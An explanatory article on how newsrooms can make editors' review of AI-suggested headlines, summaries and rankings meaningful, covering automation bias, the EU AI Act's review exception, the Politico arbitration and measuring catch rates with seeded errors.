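# Editors and algorithmic suggestions: telling real review from rubber-stamping, and designing review that works

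## How algorithmic suggestions reach an editor

News organisations use software to find, rank and summarise stories, write headlines for them and flag problems in them. In many of these uses, an editor sees the result and can reject it. An *algorithmic suggestion* is any choice or text that software presents to an editor who can reject it, and an *override* is the editor's decision to reject or change it.

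At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, described the path those suggestions take. A second model checks them before any journalist sees them, and in October 2026 it rejected about one attempt in six across all the newsrooms that use the system. Then a journalist checks what remains, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. (Trattner directs a research centre that VG's owner helps to fund.)

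An editor sees a queue of suggested headlines and a button that publishes them. If the editor clicks because a headline about a council budget reads well, the system records an approval with a name and a time. It records the same thing if the editor first opens the story, compares the headline with the third paragraph and decides that the verb is fair. The record alone therefore can't show whether the editor was *rubber-stamping*, which means approving suggestions without the examination that would reveal a wrong one.

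### What the software suggests

Suggestions differ in what an editor would have to look at to catch a bad one.

Some algorithmic suggestions concern what to cover. In *Computational News Discovery*, Diakopoulos (2020) gave that name to software that points journalists towards possible news before publication, and interviewed 18 people who had built or used it. Staff at Reach, a British newspaper group, recently gave a drafting tool a 35-page planning document about the demolition of a mill. The tool produced a ten-paragraph draft that opened with a detail from page 33, that the café at the entrance to the site would be demolished too. The café's owner learned of the plan from the local title's Facebook page, according to a Reach executive quoted in Press Gazette's *AI in the newsroom at Reuters, Reach, Independent and Metropolis*. An editor can check that lead in a minute by turning to page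 33, but would have to read the whole document, the work the tool was meant to save, to find out whether it missed a better story.

Other suggestions concern where to place a story. The New York Times ranks some of its home-page stories by algorithm, and its editors can pin an important one to the top, according to the developers' account on Nieman Lab. The editor has to weigh a story's position against everything else on the page, because a position can't be true or false.

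Reuters has an internal tool that offers an editor several headlines for the same story. The editor can check them against the story itself, which is usually one click away.

Software also writes the text. TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* reported that Business Insider ran a month-long pilot in which human editors oversaw AI-written stories, from obituaries of chief executives to the latest Powerball jackpot. Norwegian newsrooms have published AI-written summaries since 2023. An editor can check a summary against the full article, but may have to find the facts to check an AI-written obituary.

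Flags differ from other algorithmic suggestions because the material under review comes from another person and the software only marks it as suspect. Wikipedia shows its moderators algorithmic flags on edits that may be damaging. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, a study of those moderators, found that a flag had a much stronger effect on edits by registered users than on edits by unregistered ones. This is probably because moderators can see who is unregistered and already watch those people closely, so flags make the most difference on edits that nobody would otherwise have checked. The study did not cover newsrooms, but they are starting to get flags too. In 2026 Press Gazette launched a product, built with the software company Flip-Pay, that warns editors when they are about to publish copy with signs of AI manipulation.

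### Three arrangements and their defaults

Whatever the suggestion, a newsroom has to decide the editor's role. There are three common arrangements, and the most important difference between them is the *default*, or what happens if the editor does nothing.

| Arrangement | Default | What an inattentive editor causes |
|---|---|---|
| **Pick:** the editor must choose one of several suggestions | The item waits for a choice | The top option goes out, even if all the options are poor |
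| **Approve:** the editor must accept a suggestion before publication | The item stays unpublished | Delay, if the editor ignores the queue; a published error with an editor's name on it, if the editor clicks through |
| **Stop:** the item goes out unless an editor intervenes | The item goes out | An error stays in front of readers until somebody notices, and nobody has approved it |

The Reuters headline tool is an example of picking. Press Gazette reported that Reuters journalists make the final decision and answer for the content, and that the agency logs use of the tool internally but doesn't disclose it to readers. Picking invites an editor to compare only the options on the screen, although that comparison makes it look like the safest of the three. An editor who takes the best of three headlines may never ask whether any of them is right, and an editor in a hurry can take the top one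 without comparing them.

The BBC publishes an AI-assisted story only after a journalist has reviewed and approved it, according to Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026) in *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way*. The recorded approval is called a *sign-off*. People in the industry use *human in the loop* for any arrangement in which a person must act before the output takes effect, whether by picking or approving.

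Under this arrangement, an editor who ignores the queue holds up the news, and colleagues will complain. An editor who clears the queue without reading it causes no delay and looks efficient. The default therefore protects readers when an editor neglects the queue, but does little to protect them from careless review.

Some systems publish each item automatically unless someone stops it, so no editor has to approve it, even carelessly. The Los Angeles Times had a tool called "Insights" that automatically added another viewpoint to opinion pieces, and the paper was criticized when the addition to one article downplayed the Ku Klux Klan. The Guardian's Storylines feature probably also belongs in this group. It takes the headlines of the latest 200 articles on a topic, picks out three storylines and displays related articles under AI-written subtitles. In Digiday's *Why The Guardian’s first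 reader-facing AI product isn’t a chatbot*, Chris Moran, the paper's head of editorial innovation, described extensive human checking before the launch, when 20 senior editors gave detailed feedback on sample outputs over two weeks and the data science team adjusted the model. He did not describe an editor approving each new Storylines box. He did mention "a very large red button" for turning the feature off, which is a sensible safeguard, but someone still has to notice a fault before using it.

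The Times's ranking is also close to this arrangement, since the algorithm's order stands wherever no editor has pinned a story. The same default can do the opposite kind of harm on Wikipedia, where a good edit that software removes by mistake stays removed if nobody checks it. Wikimedia Design, the design team for the site's software, worked on a system that lets volunteer communities automatically prevent or revert obvious vandalism, so that moderators have time for other things.

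One of these arrangements can gradually turn into another without anyone deciding that it should. For example, adding a button that approves the whole queue at once turns an approval system into something close to a stop system, except that every item carries an editor's sign-off.

### Trusting too much, trusting too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without checking it, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Researchers have studied it mostly outside newsrooms.

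An editor who relies on algorithmic suggestions can make an error of commission by acting on a wrong suggestion, such as a headline that overstates the story, or an error of omission by missing a problem because no warning appeared. Suppose a newsroom installs a detector for AI-written copy, and it fails to flag a freelance piece with an invented author and invented sources. An editor who takes the lack of a warning as clearance and skips the phone call to the author has made an error of omission, even though the software never recommended publishing.

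Omissions are the harder form to guard against, because the editor sees nothing on the screen to disagree with. Some can't be found by checking one item at a time. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, said in the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* that nobody can tell from a single translated text whether the software favours male pronouns, but the pattern shows across 10,000 texts.

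Editors can also make the opposite mistake and reject sound advice. An editor who distrusts the software may dismiss a correct warning, or spend ten minutes replacing a good headline with a worse one. Telling editors to reject more suggestions, the obvious remedy for rubber-stamping, can easily make this mistake more common.

Three measures distinguish these faults. The *acceptance rate* is the share of all suggestions that editors approve unchanged. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong suggestions that editors reject or correct. A *false override* is the rejection of a sound suggestion.

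An invented example shows why no single measure is enough. Three editors each get the same 200 suggested headlines, ten of which are wrong. Anna approves all 200, so her acceptance rate is 100% and her catch rate is zero. Ben reads the stories and rejects exactly the ten wrong headlines. His acceptance rate is 95% and his catch rate is 100%, with no false overrides. Carla hates puns, so she rejects ten accurate headlines that contain them and approves the rest, including all ten wrong ones. Her acceptance rate is also 95%, but her catch rate is zero and she has ten false overrides.

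Carla and Ben look alike if judged only by acceptance rate. A newsroom gets that figure automatically because the system logs every click. Somebody has to know which ten headlines were wrong to work out the other two figures.

### How common this is in 2026

Most journalists now use AI for something. Muck Rack (2026), a public-relations software company, surveyed 897 journalists, mostly in the United States, and found that 82% used at least one AI tool, up from 77% a year earlier. Cision, a company in the same business, surveyed 1,899 journalists in 19 markets in January and February and found that the share who used no AI had dropped from 33% to 21%. The most common use was brainstorming story angles, interview questions and headlines, at 48%, with transcription or summarising at 41%, according to Radio Ink's *Cuts Nearly Match Misinformation as Journalists' Top Challenge* (2026). Cision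 found its respondents through its own media database and press-release network, so its exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

An older survey with a more careful sample gives a lower figure. Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* is based on a broadly representative survey of 1,004 UK journalists, conducted between August and November 2024. It found that 16% used AI at least monthly to generate parts of articles, such as headlines, and only 4% did so daily. For first drafts, the monthly figure was 10%. Some of the gap between 16% and Cision's 48% must be real growth over more than a year. Some of it comes from Cision's broader category, which grouped headlines with story angles and interview questions. Thinking up angles with a chatbot is a much looser activity than generating a headline for publication.

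Managers report a similar spread. Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) surveyed 280 digital leaders in 51 countries and territories. Among the publishers, 97% called back-end automation important, a category that includes transcription, copy-editing help and automatic metadata. The report also describes headline generators as widely adopted. Cronkite School's *A Field Report* catalogues 160 AI projects that 101 news organisations launched between late 2022 and the end of 2025. Summarising, drafting, transcription, translation and workflow automation dominate the list.

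These figures all count people, projects or opinions about tools. A reporter who asks ChatGPT for a headline once a month counts as a user, as does an editor who works through a queue of suggestions all day. The number of editors who work through such queues is unknown, though the spread of headline generators suggests it is growing.

### What newsroom policies ask of the reviewer

Newsrooms rely heavily on these editors. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, based on interviews with 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries, found that human oversight was still the primary safeguard for AI-generated content in almost every newsroom.

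*Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), from the research organisation Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), reviews 30 research articles on the subject. Three of those articles, all peer-reviewed, together cover 97 distinct policies from the European Union, Latin America and 22 individual countries. Newsrooms that have a policy tend to prioritise openness about the use of AI, human supervision of the tools and human verification of their output. Few turn those priorities into concrete steps or set up a clear mechanism for oversight. Some call for "proper" or "appropriate" use without defining the words.

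CNTI warns that research lags behind the policies, so some newsrooms will have tightened their rules since. But in late 2024, about 80% of 221 journalists from the Global South told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that their newsroom had no AI policy. In the UK survey from the same period, only 44% of journalists said their main outlet had rules on human oversight.

The policies also deal more with AI outputs than with the systems that produce them, and more with generative AI than with analytic AI. The usual verification rules therefore clearly cover an AI-written summary, but they may not cover a home-page ranking or a list of story leads, both of which shape what readers see. Guidance on tools from outside suppliers is even rarer, and 57% of the UK journalists said their main outlet used only such tools.

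Even a good policy can go unread. Claudia Báez, a member of CNTI's working group, has seen Latin American newsrooms where policies are rarely part of daily work and journalists use personal AI accounts without oversight. She wrote that the human in the loop then exists "as a concept rather than as a practical safety measure". She cited the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, where AI-generated misinformation went unnoticed for months.

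Incentives may also discourage editors from opening the story behind each headline, because doing so uses up some of the time AI saves. In a survey of 448 newsrooms by the consultancy FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA, cited by the Reuters Institute, efficiency was the most common measure of success with AI, and 42% reported time saved. An editor whose policy requires only "appropriate" supervision will not learn from it whether to open each story.

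## What an editor must do for the review to count

A newsroom whose policy requires only "appropriate" supervision can find a firmer standard in research on human oversight and, in the European Union, in law.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) asked when a person who supervises an AI system is effective. Their answer is a conceptual argument that draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, which they did not test experimentally. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they argue that it is effective only when four conditions hold. For the supervisor to reliably avert a harm, some available action must be able to avert it (*causal power*), and the supervisor must know about the danger and the action (*epistemic access*), be able to carry the action out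 (*self-control*), and want to do so (*fitting intentions*).

Suppose software writes a two-sentence summary to go at the top of a news article. The town council has voted to consult residents about closing a swimming pool, but the summary says the council voted to close it. An editor must approve the summary before it appears.

Causal power means that the editor's action changes what readers see. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. A newsroom could build one without noticing. If the software writes a new summary each time the reporter updates the article, an editor's correction may not last an hour. An unattractive option still counts as real, so an editor who can hold back a summary has causal power even if using it annoys a colleague.

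Epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision. The editor doesn't need perfect knowledge, but does need to know what the council voted for, what happens after a rejection and what kinds of mistake this software makes. Having the article one click away doesn't meet this condition if the editor doesn't know what it says. An editor who hasn't opened it can't tell that the vote was about a consultation, because the wrong summary reads perfectly well. Most rubber-stamping of summaries probably fails this condition.

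An editor has self-control if they can choose any of the available actions and follow through. Exhaustion or uneventful work can take that away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind will wander. An editor who has already approved 140 summaries that day, nearly all of them fine, is in a similar position. Replacing that editor would achieve little, because the next one's mind would wander too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and theories of how to organise work, links self-control to giving overseers a stimulating task and some autonomy.

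An editor with fitting intentions wants to catch mistakes more than to empty the queue. Conflicting roles can undermine this. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must both guard against unfair hiring software and invite only the best candidates. An editor responsible for both the accuracy of the summaries and how many go out by six o'clock faces the same conflict. Paperwork can also weaken an editor's intentions. An editor who has to file a report after every override, but not after an approval, may let a doubtful summary through.

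Sterz and colleagues also require causal power, epistemic access and self-control for moral responsibility. So if a newsroom gives an editor eight seconds for each summary and no article to compare it with, recording the editor's name does not make the editor morally responsible for an error. Much of the responsibility then lies with whoever set up the queue. People without a real choice seem to feel this. In the experiment *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw drones without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than participants who had a meaningful choice. The participants were not editors, and feelings about a crash don't show how carefully people check.

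Applying the four conditions takes a lot of judgement. Sterz and colleagues deliberately keep words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different levels of knowledge and control. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't say how much is enough. An editor can meet all four conditions and still misread the council's vote. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding out why a review step can't work than for proving that one does.

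### The EU's rule on AI-written text

Since 2 August 2026, the quality of an editor's review has also had legal consequences in the EU. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires organisations to disclose when they have used AI to generate or alter text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They need not disclose this if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or company holds *editorial responsibility*, the duty to answer for what is published.

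The rule lets a publisher run AI summaries without reviewing them, as long as it labels them. The publisher may not omit the label by claiming a review that never took place. A publisher that dislikes the label therefore has a reason to describe whatever its editors do as review.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, give examples of text that needs a label unless it qualifies for the exception. One is an AI-generated summary, on a newspaper's website, of a human-written article about a town council's decision, which is almost exactly the swimming-pool case. The rule doesn't cover a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user. On the wording of the law, it doesn't cover a home-page ranking either, because a ranking isn't text. None of the examples for this rule is a headline, but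 the Commission excludes short texts only if they don't materially communicate knowledge, opinions or facts, so an AI-written headline that reports a fact is probably covered.

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing, according to the Commission's page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. These bodies check whether products comply with EU law, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a local publisher with a turnover of €4 million would risk at most €120,000.

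### What the Commission counts as review

Under paragraphs 133 to 138 of the guidelines, either human review or editorial control qualifies for the exception. The European Commission defines human review as a "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. This review must include at least fact-checking. Editorial control requires a responsible editor or editorial body to exercise control in practice, with the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds. Those grounds should include fact-checking and the trustworthiness of sources.

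To meet this standard, the editor of the pool summary has to find out what the council voted for. Comparing the summary with an article the newsroom has already checked is presumably enough, since the Commission accepts a reviewed AI translation of a human-written article as meeting the standard. If an AI-written story has no human-written original, the editor would have to check it against the documents and people it relies on.

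The Commission rules out four substitutes for review: superficial or purely formal checks such as spell-checking, the mere existence of an editorial policy, automated review, and cursory approval without substantive engagement. The exclusion of automated review matters for newsrooms that screen suggestions with a second model, as VG does in Norway. In an EU newsroom, such a filter might well reduce errors, but it would not help the publisher qualify for the exception, which would still depend on how the journalist reviewed the suggestion.

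Even after a proper review, the publisher loses the exception for a text if AI makes a substantive change to it after sign-off. Suppose the editor corrects the pool summary, then the reporter adds a quotation and the software rewrites the summary to match. The new version needs another review or a label. The same problem would arise if a tool substantially rewrote approved copy for search engines. If automatic updates are switched on, this can happen without anyone being careless.

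Editorial responsibility is a separate requirement. Someone must hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review, and readers must be able to easily find out who that is and how to contact them. The publishing company can fill this role, so the editor who reads the text may not be the one legally responsible for it. Sterz and colleagues, by contrast, place moral responsibility with whoever has the power and knowledge to prevent the harm.

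Three of their four conditions have some counterpart in the guidelines. Authority to alter or reject a text gives an editor causal power. Relevant knowledge and a real examination provide epistemic access, and the word "deliberate" partly covers intentions. The fourth condition, self-control, has no counterpart. These paragraphs don't limit how many texts one editor may approve in an hour, although a long enough queue will make every approval cursory.

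The Commission's own examples show where it draws the line:

| AI-generated or AI-altered text | What people did | Exception applies? |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article, or summary of one | The editor-in-chief exercised editorial control; the publisher holds responsibility | Yes |
| Academic blog | Colleagues reviewed it; the research centre holds responsibility | Yes |
| Public safety warning | A public official approved it before distribution; the agency holds responsibility | Yes |
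| Listed company's sustainability report | Professionals in relevant functions, such as compliance, reviewed it | Yes |
| Translation of a human-written article | A person reviewed the translation | Yes |
| Articles about EU policy on a website | Nobody deliberately reviewed them | No |
| Articles that another AI system reviewed and edited | An editor made a superficial grammar check | No |
| Self-published book on climate change | No competent person reviewed it | No |

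The passing examples mostly identify the reviewer and give few details of the review. A public official who approves a storm warning may have checked it against the forecast or read only the first line. The failing examples are blatant, and neither group includes an editor who skims each summary, finds it plausible and clicks to approve it. The exclusion of cursory approval should cover that editor, but the Commission sets no minimum review time and lists no required steps beyond fact-checking. Its guidelines are also non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

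### How little a publisher has to record

Publishers can use the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) to show that they comply. Independent experts, chaired by Kalina Bontcheva and Anja Bechmann, drafted it, and signing is voluntary. In its press release *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), the Commission announced that it and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, had confirmed the Code as adequate for demonstrating compliance.

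Under Commitment 4 of the Code, media companies that already work under editorial standards and media regulation, including self-regulation, may use the exception by applying their existing review procedures. Commitment 4 doesn't require them to document anything. All other signatories must have a policy, identify who holds editorial responsibility and give an overview of the measures and staff they devote to review. The drafters add that these other signatories don't have to document the review of each text.

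The standard for review is therefore demanding, but there may be very little evidence that an editor met it. If the pool summary ran unlabelled with the error in it and a reader complained, the authority would ask the newspaper to explain. The newspaper might produce its editorial code, the day's rota and a log showing that an editor approved the summary at 9:02. The code is not enough, because the Commission does not count the mere existence of a policy. The log would look the same whether or not the editor had opened the article. The error proves little either, since careful editors also miss things. An authority should have no trouble with a website that employs no reviewers, but it will struggle to show that a reviewer wasn't paying attention.

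The Code's drafters state that signing it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and existing procedures help only a company that applies them. If a newspaper's rules require two editors to read every summary and the rota shows only one on duty, the newspaper has clearly broken its rules. But few newsroom policies are that concrete, and an authority can hardly catch a newspaper breaking a rule that asks only for "appropriate" care.

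Signing the Code also affects how closely the authorities are likely to examine a company. For signatories, enforcement will focus on whether they follow the Code, according to the European Commission's page on the Code of Practice. Under the guidelines, other companies should expect more detailed questions and are advised to compare their own measures with the Code's. But media companies that don't sign can also rely on their existing editorial processes, so a newspaper has much the same latitude whether or not it signs.

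Asking so little of the press is reasonable because a full record of how an editor checked an investigation could reveal who confirmed each claim and what the newspaper decided to leave out. The authorities asking for that record would be public bodies that usually deal with product compliance, and a government that disliked a newspaper might use a complaint about a missing AI label to get at its notes. Commitment 4 ends with a statement that carrying it out must not affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of information about journalists' sources.

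This argument is much stronger for investigations than for routine summaries. An editor can check a summary against an article the newspaper has already published without using a confidential source. A note that the editor opened the article and changed one verb would expose nobody. The Code allows signatories to keep such notes.

Veronika Macurova Krizova has doubts about the exception even though she took part in the working groups behind the Code. She is an intellectual-property lawyer by training and became Czech Television's first Responsible AI and Strategy Officer in January 2026. "It is very easy not to open the citation snippets," she told the Reuters Institute, meaning the source passages that some AI tools show with their answers. She added that it is just as easy to go one step further and end up with an almost finished piece. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the software provides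 epistemic access that the journalist doesn't use.

She concluded that public service media matter more than ever because they still stand for responsible work by professionals. That is unsurprising from someone who works for a public broadcaster, but it describes the EU's arrangement fairly, since the exception largely depends on trusting professionals to follow the guidelines. Her remark about the snippets is a good reason to check whether they do.

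### What the Politico arbitrator decided

Journalists at Politico, an American political news organisation, enforced a requirement for human oversight through their union contract. The contract, ratified in 2024, requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that materially affect their jobs. Any AI that Politico uses in newsgathering must also meet its ethical standards and include human oversight.

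The dispute concerned two products. "Live Summaries" published AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. The Capitol AI Report-Builder produced 500-word reports for paying professional subscribers, with headlines and citations to articles by Politico's journalists. In November 2025 an arbitrator found that the company had broken the contract in both cases.

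NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), from the winning side, gives the fullest account of the arbitrator's findings. He found that Politico had put the live summaries prominently on its home page without human editing and outside its normal content system. They contained factual errors, lacked context and broke the house style rules, and the company did not correct them. Before the hearing, the union had alleged in NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars, and that errors had disappeared without the usual correction. The subscriber reports also had no editorial review, despite containing what the arbitrator called "glaring errors".

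Techdirt's partisan article *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* reported that Joe Schatz, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, argued in defence that AI can't and shouldn't be held to journalists' ethical standards, because programmers created it. The arbitrator took accuracy and accountability as the baseline and wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) reported that Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief told staff they respected the decision.

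The case offers some support for the EU's reliance on existing procedures. Politico's journalists normally used a stylebook, a corrections process and a content system, so the arbitrator could check the AI products against these and see what was missing. The journalists also knew the procedures well and had a contract that let them object, while a reader who complains to a market surveillance authority has no such knowledge or contract.

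But this was an easy case, because nobody had edited the summaries or the reports. The arbitrator did not have to decide whether an editor who approved each summary in five seconds would have satisfied the contract. The later settlement didn't resolve that question either. After months of negotiation, Politico agreed to close the report builder and not to bring back the live summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

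## How to measure whether editors are checking

A newsroom that relies on editors' approvals needs a way to tell whether an editor who approved a suggestion in five seconds actually reviewed it. It already has the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that editors approve.

### Why a high acceptance rate proves nothing

In this invented example, two editors have the same acceptance rate, as Ben and Carla do. Each receives 200 suggestions a day, 10 of them wrong. The careful editor rejects 8 of the 10 wrong suggestions and 2% of the 190 correct ones, or 3.8 on average. That makes 11.8 rejections a day and an acceptance rate of 94.1%. The other editor also rejects 11.8 suggestions a day on average, but picks them at random.

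| Average per day | Careful editor | Random editor |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 188.2 (94.1%) | 188.2 (94.1%) |
| Errors caught | 8 | 0.6 |
| Sound suggestions rejected | 3.8 | 11.2 |
| Errors published | 2 | 9.4 |

In a five-day week, the careful editor publishes 10 errors and the random editor publishes 47. Real editors don't reject suggestions at random, but one who rejects whatever sounds clumsy will do about as badly if clumsiness is unrelated to accuracy.

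The acceptance rate depends on three things at once:

*acceptance rate = 1 − (share wrong × catch rate) − (share sound × false override rate)*

The newsroom knows only the left-hand side, so it can't work out the catch rate from that alone.

If the software's error rate is known, a very high acceptance rate can at least reveal poor review. Suppose 5% of suggestions are wrong and an editor accepts 99%. Even if every rejected suggestion was wrong, the editor caught only a fifth of the errors. If only 1% of suggestions are wrong, an editor with the same acceptance rate could have caught every error.

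A bigger sample doesn't solve the problem. Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow*, analysed nearly 3.9 million changes that users of the programmers' question-and-answer site proposed to other people's posts between 2011 and May 2023. People wrote these suggestions, not software, but the queue works like a newsroom's approval queue, except that a change generally needs two approving votes. Reviewers accepted 3,279,310 of 3,888,805, or 84.3%. (The total leaves out 147,453 edits that the site rejected automatically because somebody else had changed the post first. With those included, the rate is 81.2%.)

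The 84.3% approval rate does not measure how many of those approvals were right. The researchers assume that accepted edits are better than rejected ones, but acknowledge that reviewers sometimes let marginal edits through. They read 690 rejected edits and found that about a quarter would have introduced incorrect or harmful changes and more than half offered little improvement. To estimate how many harmful edits got through, someone would have to read a sample of the accepted edits in the same way.

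### Seeded errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to put mistakes in the queue on purpose. A *seeded error* is a known mistake that a newsroom places among the suggestions to test whether reviewers find it, and removes before publication. Two rates follow from it:

*catch rate = seeded errors rejected or corrected ÷ seeded errors shown*

*false override rate = sound suggestions rejected ÷ sound suggestions shown*

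To measure the second rate, somebody has to confirm beforehand that a set of suggestions is sound, and track those too. Without this rate, an editor who rejects everything gets a perfect score.

Researchers who study how people use AI advice also need both rates. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that appropriate reliance on AI means following good advice and resisting bad advice, so past studies have often measured the two separately. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 experiments that did so, after excluding several that measured only things like how often people agreed with the AI. The participants in 20 of the 22 were novices, so these studies are more useful for deciding how to measure reliance than for predicting how working editors will behave.

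One of those formulas picks up something a plain catch rate misses. An editor who approves a wrong summary may never have known what the council decided, or may have known and given way to the software. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses a measure that isolates the second case by recording people's own answers before they see the advice:

*relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer against wrong advice ÷ times the person started right and the advice was wrong*

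For an afternoon, a newsroom could have editors read each article and note its main fact before they see the summary. An editor who notes that the article reports a consultation, then approves a summary that reports a closure, has read the article but failed to correct the summary. That is a different problem from never opening the article.

Story positions have no right answer, but a newsroom can still measure how far the software moves an editor. Researchers call this the *weight of advice*:

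*weight of advice = (final choice − first choice) ÷ (suggestion − first choice)*

If an editor would have put a story tenth, the software suggests second, and the editor settles on sixth, the weight is 0.5 because the editor moved halfway to the suggestion. The weight measures the software's influence but does not measure whether sixth was a good place for the story.

### Choosing the errors and counting the catches

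Useful errors can be hard to plant. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience rate teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI system's scores on the screen. The researchers had changed 34 of those scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that scores had been changed. Screening later removed eight of the 34 planted errors because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video. A newsroom should have a second person check its planted errors for the same reason, since a headline can't serve as a test if two good editors disagree about whether it is misleading.

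The participants marked how far they agreed with each of the AI's scores. If one of the remaining 26 errors and one correct score were picked at random, those marks would identify the error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers separately measured whether participants moved their own ratings towards the planted score. A newsroom also has to record what happens to the text, because an editor who doubts a summary but approves it anyway lets any errors through. The 77% figure probably doesn't carry over well to news editing, because the quality of a teaching video is much more a matter of opinion than the outcome of a council vote.

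The seeded errors should also include omissions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. People may find different errors hard to spot, but an editor who reads only the summary cannot notice that it dropped the words "if the government approves the loan". A test made up of misspelt names and impossible dates would miss this weakness and score the editor too highly.

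Small tests also leave a lot of room for luck. Suppose an editor catches 32 of 40 seeded errors. The observed catch rate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 90%. One standard way to calculate it is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of seeds and *z* is 1.96:

*(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

A colleague who catches 26 of 40 has an interval of about 50% to 78%. The two ranges overlap too much to fairly call the first editor better. With four times as many seeds, the first editor's interval would narrow to about 73% to 85% (128 caught out of 160).

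### The airport precedent

Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for decades. In 2000 the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing scanners that displayed fictional guns and other threats at random and recorded how screeners responded, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). Threat image projection, as the technology is called, adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener must re-examine the bag without the fake item.

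*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The screeners knew the system was monitoring them. Fake items appeared in 2.9% of bags.

To find out how many tests it takes before differences between screeners' scores mostly reflect skill, the researchers split each person's tests in two and checked how well the halves agreed. This gives a *reliability* between 0 and 1, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. About 100 tests per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. If a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, the recommended minimum is 0.8, and reaching it took 214 tests on average.

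If seeds appear at the airport's rate, an editor who handles 200 suggestions a day would reach 100 tests in about 17 working days and 214 in about 37. An editor who handles 20 a day would need most of a year to reach 100. The exact numbers depend on how much editors differ from one another, which nobody has measured, but a small newsroom will usually learn more about the whole desk than about any one editor.

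The airport also sent people through security with actual weapons and dummy bombs. Screeners who scored better on the fake images were more likely to find these objects, though they still found a smaller share of them than of the fake images. A newsroom should expect something similar. If its seeded errors are easier to spot than the software's own mistakes, a catch rate of 80% on them is probably an overestimate.

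One likely reason for the gap is that some of the images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 test images, and about a third of the images showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may learn to recognize these signs of a test image rather than the threats themselves. Editors could do the same with seeded headlines if one colleague writes them all and keeps making the same kind of error, such as a wrong middle initial.

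The airport study also had no usable figures on false alarms, because the system counted them together with bags that screeners rightly stopped for large bottles of liquid. The study therefore couldn't distinguish screeners who were good at spotting threats from those who were just more suspicious. A newsroom can avoid this problem by tracking, from the start, how editors handle suggestions that have been verified as sound.

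### Planting errors in a live newsroom

A newsroom that seeds errors is writing falsehoods that a single click could publish. If that happens, the paper has published something it knew to be false, which is much harder to explain than an ordinary mistake.

The publishing system therefore has to block a seeded item whatever the editor clicks, including on easily forgotten routes such as phone alerts and automatic feeds to partner sites. If items are published unless an editor stops them, the newsroom should seed only a copy of the queue. Some errors are too dangerous to use even with a block in place. A wrong date for a council meeting would embarrass the paper if it were published, but a wrong name for a murder suspect could ruin somebody's life. The best seeds are probably mistakes the software has made and somebody has corrected, because they are realistic and nobody has to invent them.

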